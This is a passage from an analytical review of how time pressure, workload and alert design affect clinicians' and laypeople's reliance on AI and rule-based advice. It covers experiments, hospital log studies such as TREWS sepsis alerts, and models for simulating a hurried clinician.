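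Some experiments have produced far more overreliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Sánchez cautions that real systems are wrong much less often, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

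Reliance on advice from a language model varies just as widely within a single study. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) analyses 736 answers from 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% on their own to 82.6% with the model's help. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it came without a supporting citation, but only 35% when it came with one. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have called a source supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Still, resistance differed by 57 percentage points between the two cases, while the countdown changed reliance by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two measures aren't equivalent, but the contrast suggests that what appears beside the advice may matter more than a few seconds of time.

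Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by it. Sánchez also describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult a language model with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who got its unaltered suggestions. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training helped. In another experiment in the same review, wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice.

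Clinicians also make errors of omission when they work with AI. Sánchez cites a small study in which ten breast-screening readers worked with and without AI. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

### Laypeople treating aliens

Experiments with laypeople can use many more participants and compare more conditions, but their tasks are less realistic. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens. Each alien had its own symptoms and its own treatment rules, so the task needed logic but no medical knowledge. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one that also worked scored 0.5, and the others scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score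 of 0.70. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that people followed.

Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's advice immediately, or only after giving a first answer, or got a random mixture of these arrangements. People under time pressure saw one timer for the whole session and another that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. They could run over, but the numbers turned red and went below zero.

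In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, with the timers on in every other shift. Among those who saw advice immediately, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.13). The comparison was flawed because people kept hurrying after the timers were gone, so the results from shifts without timers partly reflected the after-effects of time pressure.

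The same thing could have happened to the pathologists, since some of them began each round with the countdown and then continued without it. If they kept hurrying without it, the experiment would underestimate the effect of time pressure. Its analyses do not test for this.

Swaroop and colleagues solved the problem in a second experiment by giving each of 316 new participants a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or without them.

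| Help from the AI | Score without → with timers | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | n/a |
| Advice immediately | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

When advice appeared immediately, time pressure raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). This is stronger evidence of an effect on overreliance than the pathology experiment provides. The rise was smaller when people had to answer before seeing the advice, and overreliance fell slightly in the mixed group.

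Following the AI more often may have been reasonable. Under time pressure, people who worked alone scored 0.51, compared with the AI's 0.70, so its advice had become more reliable relative to their own judgement. People who saw advice immediately scored 0.03 points less per alien but took little more than half as long, so they earned roughly 1.1 points a minute instead of 0.6. That trade-off could be worthwhile when many patients are waiting, provided that an occasional wrong medicine isn't disastrous.

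Some of the rise may be coincidental agreement rather than reliance. Half of the AI's faulty recommendations were medicines that worked but weren't the best. A hurried person who takes the first medicine that works, as Simon's satisficer would, will sometimes choose the same one while ignoring the AI. Telling the two apart would require knowing how often people who worked without the AI chose the medicine it would have recommended.

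Swaroop and colleagues also split participants at the median by how much they overrelied on the AI. A participant's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with or without a timer. The less reliant group scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the more reliant group did not. In the mixed condition, the more reliant participants under time pressure scored 55% on hard questions when advice appeared immediately and 70% when they had to answer first. An AI system could perhaps use a person's early behaviour to decide when to hold back its advice.

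A median split always produces two groups, so the result shows a stable tendency, not two distinct kinds of people. People who copy fewer wrong answers will also score higher almost by definition. Swaroop and colleagues partly addressed this by grouping people by their behavior in the first half of the session and scoring them on the second, and the result was much the same. In the first experiment, a person's behavior in their first shift predicted later overreliance only if that shift had timers. Personality questionnaires predicted it marginally at best, and some of the correlations in the article don't match the significance levels printed beside them.

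### Time to look and time to reconsider

A deadline can shorten the time for forming an opinion, the time for considering the advice, or both. Swaroop and colleagues summarise a study by Cao and colleagues that varied the two separately for people who answered before seeing the AI's advice. Less time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI. Less time to revise that answer usually reduced reliance, as one would expect if hurried people choose the option that takes the least effort, which is to leave their answer unchanged.

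Research on anchoring suggests a similar explanation. On one common account, people start from an initial figure and adjust it until they are satisfied or run out of time. A shorter deadline should therefore leave them closer to the initial figure, whether it is the AI's or their own. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict students' performance with an AI system's help, and found that extra time helped them move away from its prediction. But Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of consumers' price judgements in which time pressure did not significantly affect anchoring.

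In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 laypeople pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. They limited only the viewing time, so participants could take as long as they liked to answer after the photographs disappeared. Participants then saw a facial recognition system's result and answered again, still without the photographs. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

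Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after viewing the faces for two seconds, compared with 14.8% after ten. The difference was statistically significant, and the article's title describes it as increased reliance. But people made more mistakes in their first answers after two seconds, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often. The averages in the article imply that first answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and 68% after ten. Dividing the changed answers by the wrong first answers gives about 48% and 46%. By this rough measure, people were only slightly more willing to defer to the system after two seconds, and most of the increase came from disagreeing with it more often. Hua and colleagues also point out that people had more opportunities to change their answers, but they don't make this calculation.

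They had also expected time pressure to make people accept more of the system's errors. When the system was wrong, participants' second answers were less accurate than their first, by a relative 44% after two seconds of viewing, 45% after five and 31% after ten. The difference between viewing times was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), but each participant saw only two of the system's errors at each viewing time. An earlier version with easier faces showed the expected pattern, but that was not statistically significant either. These results neither establish nor rule out an effect of time pressure on overreliance.

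Confidence better predicted who would follow a wrong verdict. People changed their answer to match it on 33% of trials when they had called their first answer a guess, and on 6.7% when they had been definite. Time pressure might therefore increase reliance by lowering confidence, but the pathologists' confidence barely changed. With AI advice, it averaged 3.65 on a five-point scale without the countdown and 3.63 with it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest this decrease could help explain the higher reliance, but a difference of 0.02 is too small to explain much.

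### Why the results disagree

Earlier research on automation is also mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008) as evidence that time constraints make people depend more on automation, and Rieger and Manzey (2022) as evidence that people rely on it less in time-critical situations. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on context, which is surely true but explains little unless we know which features of the context matter. The experiments with pathologists, alien patients and faces differ in several features that could matter.

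| | Rosbach and colleagues | Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | Hua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 pathology professionals | 316 laypeople | 129 laypeople |
| Time limit | 10 seconds, but late answers allowed | 60 seconds per alien, but late answers allowed | Photographs vanish after 2, 5 or 10 seconds |
| Quality of advice | Highly accurate on about half of the images | Average score 0.70 | 92.3% right |
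| When people gave their own answer | Two weeks before the advice | Only some groups, just before the advice | Just before the advice |
| How people could check the advice | Look at the tissue until it blurred | Work through the rules on the screen | Only from memory |
| Effect of less time on following wrong advice | No change in frequency | Up 18 points when advice appeared immediately | No significant change |

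The accuracy of the advice should matter because time pressure makes people's own answers worse. That makes a very accurate system more worth following, but a poor one may still not be. But each of these three experiments used a single system, so accuracy varied only between studies, along with the task, the participants and everything else. The table can't show which difference was responsible for the different results.

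The effort needed to check AI advice may be just as important. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps clinicians most when they can check its output easily, for instance by inspecting a region that it has marked on a scan. It may help less when checking a diagnosis means repeating most of the reasoning. If so, time pressure should have the most effect when checking is possible but slow. People can still make a one-second check under a deadline, and a deadline makes no difference when checking is impossible, as it was once the photographs of faces had vanished. In the alien puzzles, people could check the advice by slowly working through the rules, and these puzzles produced the clearest rise in overreliance. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because it is one match among three very different experiments.

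The designs also help separate some of the possible reasons people rely more on advice when hurried. They may form a weaker opinion and sensibly give it less weight, form a sound opinion but have no time to compare it with the advice, or take whichever answer is in front of them. In the face-matching experiment, less time could affect only people's opinions, and their willingness to give way to the advice hardly changed. Swaroop and colleagues found the largest rise in reliance when an answer was on the screen from the start, which fits the third explanation. But people who answered before seeing advice also spent 55 seconds on each alien, compared with 41 for those who saw it immediately, so the extra time may be why their reliance rose less.

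The pathology experiment can't separate these reasons, because one countdown covered looking at the tissue, reading the AI's figure and comparing the two. But a hospital that wanted to give its pathologists a few more seconds would need to know whether to add them before or after the advice appears. Adding them before might help pathologists form a sounder opinion. If pathologists behave like the laypeople in Cao and colleagues' study, extra time afterwards could make them follow the AI more, which would help only when the AI was right.

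## What do clinicians do with advice on a busy ward or in an emergency?

A doctor on a ward decides how much time to give each piece of advice while other patients wait, with no set time limit. Hospital software logs what she clicks and when, often for years and for hundreds of her colleagues, so the logs cover far more decisions than any experiment with a timer. But the logs seldom show how rushed she was, so researchers have to estimate that from the number of patients she saw, the number of alerts she received or the time of day. These studies all involve clinicians, although much of the software they used follows fixed rules and involves no AI.

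### Too much work, or too many useless alerts?

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to earlier research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings as they receive more of them. Clinicians may have too much work to read each alert properly, or they may see so many uninformative alerts that they stop expecting to learn anything from them. More staff would help with overwork, and hospitals can switch off useless alerts.

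Ancker and colleagues looked for both causes in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The software, which used no AI, showed them about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. The researchers then compared the clinicians, adjusting for differences such as how sick their patients were.

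| Difference between clinicians | Relative change in acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| 100 more visits a year | +1% (could be chance) |
| One more reminder per visit | −30% |
| Share of repeated reminders higher by 5 percentage points | −10% |

About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats, meaning that the same clinician got the same alert about the same patient more than once within a year. Ancker and colleagues conclude that uninformative alerts and complex work cause alert fatigue. They found no evidence that workload itself had an effect.

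Visits per year are a poor measure of time pressure, though. A doctor who works two frantic days a week can have fewer visits than one who works five calm days. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that they had no information about time pressure or interruptions. Their result suggests that clinicians who see more patients over a year don't accept fewer alerts, but we can infer little from it about how clinicians respond to alerts when they are rushed.

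The 30% drop is also ambiguous, because a shortage of time could explain most of it. Suppose a doctor has time to act on 0.6 reminders per visit on average, however many appear. With 3.2 reminders, the median in this study, she would accept 19% of them. With 4.2 she would accept 14%, a relative fall of 24%, even if she read every reminder with full attention.

The repeated alerts are better evidence that clinicians override alerts because the alerts are uninformative. When clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it the first time. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. A doctor who had a good reason to override a warning in March usually still has that reason in June, so the repeat gives her no new information.

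A third possibility is that people get used to an alert, however informative it is. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that clinicians' response peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. That decline was probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out that clinicians get used to alerts, and the same article cites a study in which their response to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

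Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists still overrode 86% of alerts after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, down from 93% before. Removing alerts that almost everyone overrode accounts for some of that drop, because it lowers the average even if pharmacists treat the remaining alerts the same way.

Research on other kinds of alert has found a similar pattern. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that looked at alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of the studies found mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms and sometimes switch them off. Staff can also ignore a relevant alert if it comes at the wrong moment. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they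 opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

### Sepsis alerts from a learned model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs are easy to miss, so many hospitals use software to look for them. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed figures on how clinicians respond to an AI system that does this. TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a machine-learning model that Johns Hopkins researchers developed and ran in five hospitals between 2018 and 2020.

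TREWS puts an icon beside the patient's name instead of interrupting the clinician. If she clicks on it, she sees why the system raised the alert and can record whether she believes the patient has sepsis, which counts as confirming or overriding the alert. She can also leave the icon alone. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study based on interviews with 20 clinicians at one hospital that adopted TREWS, reports that the hospital had previously used a fixed-rule alert that popped up whenever a patient met a short list of criteria.

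Clinicians eventually recorded a judgement on 89% of the 31,591 TREWS alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, reports that in 2023 staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a different sepsis model, made by the records company Epic. Both groups were presumably busy. About a quarter of TREWS alerts concerned patients who had sepsis by the researchers' later criteria, whereas Henry and colleagues cite a share of 2.4% for a widely used commercial system. This again suggests that clinicians are more likely to respond to informative alerts. But the systems also differ in how clinicians see and answer their alerts, and "acknowledged" may not mean the same as "evaluated". Some of the researchers who studied TREWS also stand to earn money from it.

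Henry and colleagues compared busy and quiet periods within the TREWS hospitals. For 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert, they checked whether a clinician had evaluated the alert within three hours. A timely evaluation was 6% less likely when the unit had received an unusually high number of alerts in the past day. It was 1% less likely when the unit had admitted an unusually high number of patients in the past three hours, a difference that could easily be chance. As in the New York clinics, the number of alerts mattered more than the number of patients, but this study measured workload over hours instead of a year.

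Clinicians were 22% more likely to evaluate an alert in time if they worked in the emergency department, and also 22% more likely if they had evaluated another alert in the past month. Neither effect is large. Emergency clinicians are among the most hurried people in a hospital, so the first result would be odd if pressure mainly made people ignore advice. Henry and colleagues suggest that a heavy workload may make emergency clinicians rely on the tool more. The researchers also point out that emergency staff follow fixed procedures for sepsis and spend more time in the record system, where they see the icon.

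Together, these studies suggest that the main cause of alert fatigue is too many uninformative alerts rather than too much work. They are much weaker evidence that workload has no effect, because none of them measured how much time a clinician had when the alert appeared.

### An override can be the right decision

Clinicians overrode 62% of the TREWS alerts that they evaluated. How alarming that is depends on how many of those patients had sepsis, which the researchers could check because they later identified sepsis cases from the full records. The following table is based on their counts.

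| | Clinician confirmed | Clinician overrode |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient had sepsis** | 5,388 | 2,215 |
| **Patient did not have sepsis** | 5,256 | 15,384 |

Clinicians overrode 17,599 alerts, 87% of which were for patients without sepsis. Only 51% of the alerts they confirmed were for patients who had it. By this standard, confirmations were wrong far more often than overrides, so pressing clinicians to override less would mostly discourage correct decisions. Clinicians confirmed 5,256 of the 20,640 wrong alerts, an overreliance rate of 25%.

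The standard is open to doubt. It counts sepsis that developed a day after the alert, even if the clinician was right that the patient had none at the time. Early antibiotics might also stop an infection before it damages any organs, making a correct confirmation look false. The two kinds of error also differ in harm. Unneeded antibiotics are usually less dangerous than untreated sepsis, so the 2,215 missed cases may matter more than the 5,256 false confirmations.

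Most logs don't allow even this much checking. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts and couldn't review them by hand, so they don't know how many overrides were mistakes. They note that many overrides are appropriate because clinicians know things about the patient that aren't in the record. For example, a patient may have taken two supposedly incompatible drugs together for years without trouble.

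Henry and colleagues separately examined alerts that clinicians were wrong to dismiss. Among 2,463 patients who had sepsis, were evaluated promptly and received a substantial course of antibiotics, clinicians dismissed 712 alerts (29%). They were 46% more likely to dismiss the alert when the patient was severely ill in general, possibly because another condition seemed to explain the symptoms. They were also 28% more likely to dismiss it when the typical signs of sepsis were absent. Alerts are most useful in these cases, since textbook cases are easier to recognise without help.

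They also report about 20% more wrong dismissals in the evening and about 20% more at night. They attribute this to the emergency department filling up during the day, and suggest that a busy clinician may see dismissing the alert as faster than evaluating it and completing the paperwork. This would fit the hypothesis that time pressure favours whichever action takes the least effort on the screen. However, if workload were the reason, one would also expect more dismissals when a unit had just admitted many patients, and there was no such increase.

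The 20% may also be too high. The adjusted ratio is 1.20 for the evening shift, 1.19 for the night shift and 1.12 for the day shift. Three shifts that make up the whole day can't all have more dismissals than the rest of the day, so these ratios must be relative to some other baseline. Dividing 1.20 by 1.12 suggests that wrong dismissals were only about 7% more likely on the evening shift than on the day shift.

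### Answers that come late

Clinicians can answer TREWS alerts whenever they like, so the system's records show how long they took. Henry and colleagues give running totals, and subtracting each total from the next separates early answers from late ones.

| Time from alert to evaluation | All alerts | Confirmed | Alerts on patients with sepsis | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 16,768 | 37% | 4,343 | 73% |
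| 1 to 3 hours | 6,214 | 39% | 1,600 | 72% |
| 3 to 6 hours | 2,038 | 37% | 542 | 68% |
| More than 6 hours | 3,223 | 41% | 1,118 | 63% |
| Never | 3,348 | – | 430 | – |

Clinicians left nearly half of the alerts unanswered for more than an hour, and a fifth for more than six. Their late evaluations were somewhat less accurate, both for patients with sepsis and for those without. Among patients with sepsis, clinicians confirmed 73% of the alerts they evaluated within an hour but only 63% of those they evaluated after six hours. Among patients without sepsis, confirmations rose from 24% to 28%. Henry and colleagues describe the confirmation rate as nearly constant over time, which is true for all alerts together.

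The delay may not have caused this. Clinicians probably turned first to patients who were obviously ill and left the doubtful cases for later, and doubtful cases are harder to judge whenever they are judged. Some late answers will have come from clinicians who saw the icon and decided to wait for a blood test, and others from clinicians who were with another patient and didn't notice it. The log records the same gap for both. Some clinicians may also have started treatment without recording anything in TREWS, so even "never" doesn't always mean that nobody acted.

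Delay in confirming an alert seems to matter for treatment. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when they didn't, after adjustment for differences between patients. But part of that difference would exist without any alert, because a clinician who already suspects sepsis will both confirm and order antibiotics quickly.

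Deferral under time pressure is clearer in general practice, where a doctor can ask the patient to come back. *Workload and workflow implications* (2023), a review of decision support in general practice, found five articles in which using the software changed the conversation so much that clinicians arranged follow-up appointments to keep consultations from running late. The review isn't specific to AI, and it doesn't report what share of decisions doctors postponed.

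Psychological research might suggest the opposite. In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Consumer Choice Deferral* (1999), Dhar and Nowlis found that time pressure made shoppers, who had no AI advice, less likely to put off a choice when the options were hard to choose between. The difference may depend on what postponing achieves. A doctor with a full waiting room gains ten minutes by booking another appointment, whereas a shopper with a deadline for comparing two products can finish by picking one that is better on some feature. If so, deadlines would reduce deferral and queues would increase it, but none of these studies tests both.

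### When using the system looks like weakness

Besides taking time, consulting a computer in front of a patient may make a doctor look incompetent. Liang and Xue (2022) studied this problem in *Save Face or Save Life*, surveying 182 physicians in a large Chinese hospital over time and then interviewing some of them. Physicians who found the decision support system useful resisted its recommendations less, and those who felt that using it made them lose face resisted them more. Fear of losing face had a stronger effect on physicians with more professional autonomy.

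High time pressure strengthened both effects. In an earlier paper, *Face Loss and Resistance to Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2016), Liang and Xue explained why they expected this. Outpatient doctors in large Chinese hospitals often have only a few minutes per patient, despite a government requirement of at least eight. A useful system helps them find what matters quickly, while a doctor with more time can ask a colleague instead. But people in a hurry also give more weight to negative information, and using a system that threatens their standing adds to their stress, which they can reduce by avoiding the system since they can't create more time.

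A simple equation shows what follows from this. Let T be time pressure, U how useful a physician finds the system and F how much face she expects to lose by using it. Then

resistance = a + d·T − (b₁ + b₂·T)·U + (c₁ + c₂·T)·F

where b₁, b₂, c₁ and c₂ are positive. One more unit of time pressure changes resistance by d − b₂·U + c₂·F. If d is near zero, pressure makes a physician less resistant when she values the system and isn't embarrassed by it, and more resistant when she expects little help and a good deal of embarrassment. In a hospital with both kinds of physician, the average effect could be close to nothing. That might be one reason why studies that look only at averages find so little effect of workload.

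Liang and Xue measured resistance with survey questions rather than by recording individual decisions. A physician who scores high may override advice more often, or may avoid opening the system. Their 2016 paper discusses clinical guidelines, order sets and drug warnings, so the finding may not fully apply to AI advice. Physicians in other countries may also worry less about face, although Liang and Xue argue that the concept applies outside China.

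### A crisis in the operating room

In an emergency, the pressure comes from the patient's condition. Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues (2025), in *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process*, put 14 anaesthetic teams through a simulated crisis at a German teaching hospital. In each team, an anaesthesiologist and a nurse looked after a mannequin during an appendix operation. After two minutes, its heart rate rose and its oxygen level fell. The cause was malignant hyperthermia, a rare reaction to anaesthetic drugs that can kill within minutes and at first resembles several other problems. The scenario ended when the team ordered dantrolene, the drug that treats the reaction.

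Seven randomly chosen teams had a decision support system called Cassandra. When they entered a suspected diagnosis, the screen showed its symptoms beside six alternatives and marked each symptom that the patient had. Cassandra was a prototype. The teams believed that it detected the symptoms, but a researcher in the next room updated them by hand. The study therefore tests how teams work with such a display, not how well an AI model assesses a patient.

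Teams with Cassandra took 545 seconds on average to settle on the diagnosis, and teams without it took 519. With only seven teams in each group, the 95% interval on the difference runs from roughly four minutes faster with Cassandra to five minutes slower, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it slows teams down. Nurses with Cassandra reported a lower workload than nurses without it (7.7 versus 10.7 points on a standard questionnaire, p = 0.03). The difference among anaesthesiologists was smaller and could be due to chance.

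The researchers also analysed video of the teams' conversations. Anaesthesiologists without Cassandra often decided early, many of them before ordering a blood gas analysis, a test that makes the diagnosis more reliable. They then telephoned a senior physician, but in five of six teams the call did not influence the decision, because the anaesthesiologist had already decided. All seven teams with Cassandra ordered the blood test, apparently because the screen listed symptoms that only the test could confirm. These teams talked through the alternatives, the nurse contributed more, and they usually called the senior physician later, once they had a diagnosis.

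So the system seems to have made people check more under pressure, at least partly because it asked for their own diagnosis first and then showed them what they hadn't yet looked at. It may also have replaced some requests for a second opinion, which is a form of deferral. That could be harmful if the system were wrong, since the senior physician would hear about the case only after the team had committed itself. But Cassandra's information was correct, and the scenario continued until each team found the right answer, so overreliance could not appear. Wolf and colleagues compared teams with and without the system under the same pressure, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the pressure had.

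Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, cite a simulated cardiac emergency, without AI, in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. In a crisis, clinicians may therefore find it easier to use advice that fits a familiar checklist than advice that takes discussion. Hou and colleagues also interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians in the United States, who worried that AI could disrupt coordination within their teams. The interviews collected opinions about possible systems rather than observations of decisions.

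### Advice during a live consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested advice that appears while a doctor is still talking to the patient. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. The cases were deliberately difficult. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the other 120, the physicians had no diagnostic help, not even a search engine. In every consultation, they could submit up to three diagnoses.

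With the assistant, physicians submitted at least one correct diagnosis in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% without it. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (p = 0.01). The gain for physicians' first-ranked diagnosis was smaller and could be due to chance.

To measure overreliance, the researchers also ran the assistant during the unassisted consultations but hid its suggestions, so they could see how often physicians matched a wrong suggestion by coincidence. When the AI was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) with suggestions visible and 19 of 47 (40%) with them hidden. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% interval −3 to 37), so overreliance is likely but not certain.

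An experiment that recorded only visible advice would have counted the whole 57% as overreliance. The AI heard only the conversation, which is probably why physicians agreed so often with suggestions they couldn't see. If a physician pursued a wrong idea and asked only about symptoms that fitted it, she would steer the AI towards the same mistake.

The assistant lengthened the average consultation from 329 to 364 seconds (11%). In a clinic with 30 patients, an extra 35 seconds per patient would add about 17 minutes. A doctor who was already running late would have to make up that time, perhaps by ignoring the screen. Physicians in this experiment could take longer because nobody was waiting and there was no time limit.

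The one hint about workload is that the assistant seemed to help less when a physician had completed more consultations in the previous two hours, but this could be chance (p = 0.08). It also seemed to help more later in a physician's series of 20 cases (p = 0.12), which doesn't suggest steadily growing fatigue. Physicians worked from home, so one who did many consultations in two hours may have been in a hurry or may just have had more free time.

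The assistant appeared to help most with hard cases, and in the easiest quarter of cases accuracy was about 8 points lower with it than without it. If that is real, doctors in a rush would be better off ignoring it on simple cases. But the researchers classified cases by how well the unassisted physicians had done on them. Some cases will have looked easy because those physicians were lucky, and the assisted group would do worse on those cases even if the assistant had no effect. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, which newer models now outperform, and was wrong in 38% of consultations. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

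### Busy shifts differ in more than workload

Even if a log shows that clinicians override more advice on busy shifts, time pressure may not be the cause. More patients may arrive on a winter evening because a virus is going round, and those patients may be sicker than usual. The staff may also be different, since junior doctors often cover nights. And the advice may be less accurate, because a model trained mostly on typical patients can fail on an unusual group. Any of these could change how often clinicians override advice, even without time pressure.

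In the raw TREWS data, clinicians on units that had just admitted many patients were 17% less likely to dismiss an alert on a patient with sepsis. After Henry and colleagues adjusted for patients, staff and setting, the difference shrank to 2%, which could be chance, so it is weak evidence that busy clinicians trusted the system more.

Differences between departments could cause this. Suppose emergency clinicians always dismiss 20% of alerts and ward clinicians always dismiss 50%, however busy they are. If 80% of alerts in busy periods come from the emergency department, the overall dismissal rate is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26%. If only half of the alerts in quiet periods do, the rate is 35%. The overall rate is therefore lower when the hospital is busy, although no one has changed their behaviour. In the TREWS data, emergency clinicians did dismiss 61% fewer alerts than other clinicians before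 adjustment.

Statistical adjustment can only account for factors the hospital records. Henry and colleagues had data on patients' age, severity scores and chronic illnesses, but knew little about clinicians' backgrounds or their attitudes to such tools. Comparing each clinician's decisions during quiet and busy hours in the same department removes the effect of lasting differences between clinicians, including unmeasured ones, but not of differences between the patients they see at those times.

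Researchers can reduce that problem by using arrivals unrelated to the patient in question. Suppose the system raises an alert about a woman already in a hospital bed at six on a Tuesday evening. On some Tuesdays, ten other people have arrived in the last hour, and on others only three have. Patients like her should be about equally ill on average in both cases, so a difference in how staff treat their alerts is more likely to come from the crowding. This works less well after a large accident or during an epidemic, when the new arrivals also change which staff are on duty or which diagnosis comes to mind.

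Random assignment is better where a hospital can manage it. The hospital could add a doctor on randomly chosen evenings, since it can't send patients to the emergency department at random, and see whether overrides change. It could also switch off repeated alerts for a random half of its clinicians, which would test whether clinicians override alerts because they are uninformative, without changing anyone's workload. For safety, it would have to start with alerts that experts agree are of little use.

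Before relying on a new system, a hospital could also hide its advice from clinicians, as in the Madrid simulation, in some randomly chosen cases. Comparing those cases with the ones where clinicians saw the advice would show how much it changed decisions on quiet and busy shifts. A larger effect on busy shifts could still be due to sicker patients rather than time pressure, so the hospital would also need to vary the staffing.

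## How can limited time be written into a simulated clinician?

A programmer can double a simulated clinician's queue by changing one number, but how she responds depends on her simulation policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. SimClinician has such a rule, and there are at least five other ways to write one. Time pressure can penalize slow actions, lower the amount of evidence she requires, push her towards quicker strategies, or act through a queue and a store of attention that change from case to case. A programmer can also tell a language model to hurry. These policies differ on whether a hurried clinician confirms more or less. The worked figures in this section are invented, and most of the experiments behind the policies used laypeople.

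### A price on slow actions

The simplest policy takes the rule of choosing the action with the best balance of benefit and time, and adds some randomness. Let U be how good an action looks for this patient, t the minutes it takes and λ the value of a minute. Then

P(a) = exp(β(U_a − λ·t_a)) / Σ exp(β(U_b − λ·t_b))

where the sum runs over every action b on offer. β sets how reliably she picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she always takes the best one.

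Suppose β = 1 and the advice looks doubtful. Confirming has a U of 8 and takes half a minute, overriding has a U of 8.5 and takes 2 minutes, and deferring has a U of 9 and takes 4 minutes. The lower half of the table keeps these benefits but swaps the times for confirming and overriding, as with a drug warning that the doctor can override with one click.

| | Confirm | Override | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
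| Confirming quickest, λ = 0.1 | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Confirming quickest, λ = 1 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| Overriding quickest, λ = 0.1 | 19% | 37% | 43% |
| Overriding quickest, λ = 1 | 11% | 84% | 4% |

The same increase in pressure triples the rate of confirming on one screen and nearly halves it on the drug warning. A simulation built on the rule "busy clinicians confirm more" will therefore get the drug warning wrong. But these results depend on the formula's assumption that pressure favours the quickest action, so they aren't evidence that real clinicians behave this way.

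A queue can be simulated with a penalty for time spent, which makes slow actions less attractive, but a strict countdown needs to rule out any action that takes too long. With a one-minute deadline on the original screen, the simulated clinician would only be able to confirm, however good the other two actions looked.

Pressure might also make people more erratic, which would lower β instead of raising λ. With β at 0.2 and λ still at 0.1, the shares on the original screen become 31%, 33% and 35%. Confirming rises from 23%, as it does when λ rises, so a researcher with data from that screen alone could mistake the cause. The other screen distinguishes the two causes, because a higher λ reduces confirming there and a lower β increases it.

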